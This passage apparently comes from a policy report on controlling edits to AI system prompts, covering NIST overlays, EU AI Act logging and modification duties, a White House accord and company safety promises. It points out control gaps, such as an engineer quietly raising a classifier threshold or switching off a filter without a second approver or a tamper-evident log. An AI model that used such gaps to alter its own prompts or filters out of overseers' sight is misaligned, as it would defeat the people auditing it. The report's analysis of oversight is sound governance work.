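NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select controls for a particular use and explain how to apply them. NIST has renamed the project, and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page lists configuration settings, model weights and training data among the components that the overlays may address.

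That page was last updated in October 2026, but its newest document is still an outline from January. The outline gives NIST's plan to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, so the schedule has probably slipped (NIST, 2026). The volume on generative AI comes third and the one for AI developers fourth. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

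The outline covers only predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or score, and its two examples are predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. But it warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", so it extends the usual analysis of a change's impact to cover the model's behaviour as well as security and privacy. It would also give AI agents and other automated services their own identities and only the permissions they need, which would help an investigator tell an agent's edit from an employee's.

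NIST proposes to include the controls on approving changes and restricting who can make them. Its draft list, which it describes as incomplete, has neither dual authorisation nor cryptographic protection of audit records. The outline assumes that an organisation already meets the moderate baseline. If the later volumes make the same assumption and NIST does not add the two missing controls, a company could follow them without an automatic gate or a tamper-evident log.

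NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them, so companies will be free to ignore those they dislike.

### Operating logs and modifications in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because many people use it. But the duties would cover a language model that a recruitment firm uses to rank applications, so they would be relevant if an employee of the software's supplier edited the system prompt to favour graduates of three universities.

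Articles 12, 19 and 26 concern records of the system in operation. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the firm using the system. These logs might show when the system's rankings shifted, but not necessarily that someone had edited the prompt, or who had done so.

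Article 17 is closer to change management. It requires the supplier to have a quality management system that includes written procedures for managing modifications to the product. The supplier must also keep technical documentation for ten years, and this documentation must describe relevant changes. When an applicant complains after a year, the operating logs might be gone, but a description of the edit might survive if the supplier knew about the edit and considered it relevant.

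The two sets of duties overlap in Article 12, which requires logs of events that help to identify a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. An edit that introduces bias into hiring might qualify, but someone has to recognise it as a substantial modification, and the employee who made it has an incentive to call it a small correction.

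None of these articles mentions system prompts, requires a second approver or specifies a tamper-evident log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour, but an employee with valid access is not obviously a third party.

A prompt can also change who has to comply. ETSI notes that operators can become "providers" under the Act if they change a system. For example, a firm that buys a general assistant and writes a prompt that turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants could take on a provider's duties, including the procedures in Article 17.

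Technical standards will supply much of the missing detail. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the contents list of a draft logging standard, which includes a clause on protecting logs and another on events that may indicate a substantial modification. A second draft, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sets out common requirements for logging in AI systems and went out for comment in November 2025. For Article 17, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* describes a quality management standard that includes managing changes after a system goes on sale. These summaries and the contents list don't show how strong the log protection will be. It could range from a password to a chain of hashes with outside witnesses.

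An assessment made before a product's launch soon goes out of date. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and its specification TS 104 008 describes automated, continuous assessment. For prompts, this might mean checking every new version against the rules as it goes live, using data from the live servers as well as the approved file.

Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products apply a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The original dates stand unless the postponement became law first, so a company should check the Act's current text before relying on the later dates.

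### The White House accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

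The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might be expected to apply. Until the standards are out, each auditor and company would have to agree on what to examine, and a company could steer the audit towards controls it already handles well.

Whether the accord improves the handling of prompts depends largely on those standards. "Internal controls" is a term from accounting, where auditors routinely test who can change a company's financial software and whether someone else approved each change. They could test prompt changes in much the same way, by picking a server at random, comparing its live settings with the approved version, and tracing any difference through the log. If the standards require only a written policy, an auditor could confirm that the policy exists without learning whether anyone can get around it.

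### What companies promise and what they do

AI companies have made their most specific promises about prompts after incidents. xAI promised in May 2025 that employees would not be able to edit Grok's prompt without review, and Anthropic promised in April 2026 to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's prompt. Each promise covers one product, and the company can withdraw it.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change. This rule covers decisions by the company's leaders. It would not help much against an engineer who quietly raised a classifier's threshold, because the official requirement would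 stay the same while the live service stopped meeting it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed stricter change management and two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic presented these controls mainly as a defence against the theft of weights. Two-party authorisation for access to weights does not by itself stop one person from switching off a filter, such as one of those on Fable 5.

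There is little evidence of what companies do in practice. Neither the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies nor the study of prompt changes on GitHub measured how many companies require a second approver for a prompt edit, or how many keep a log that the person making the edit can't alter.

In a 2024 public consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the UK government's plan for a code and a global standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government did not report how many respondents already logged their prompt changes.
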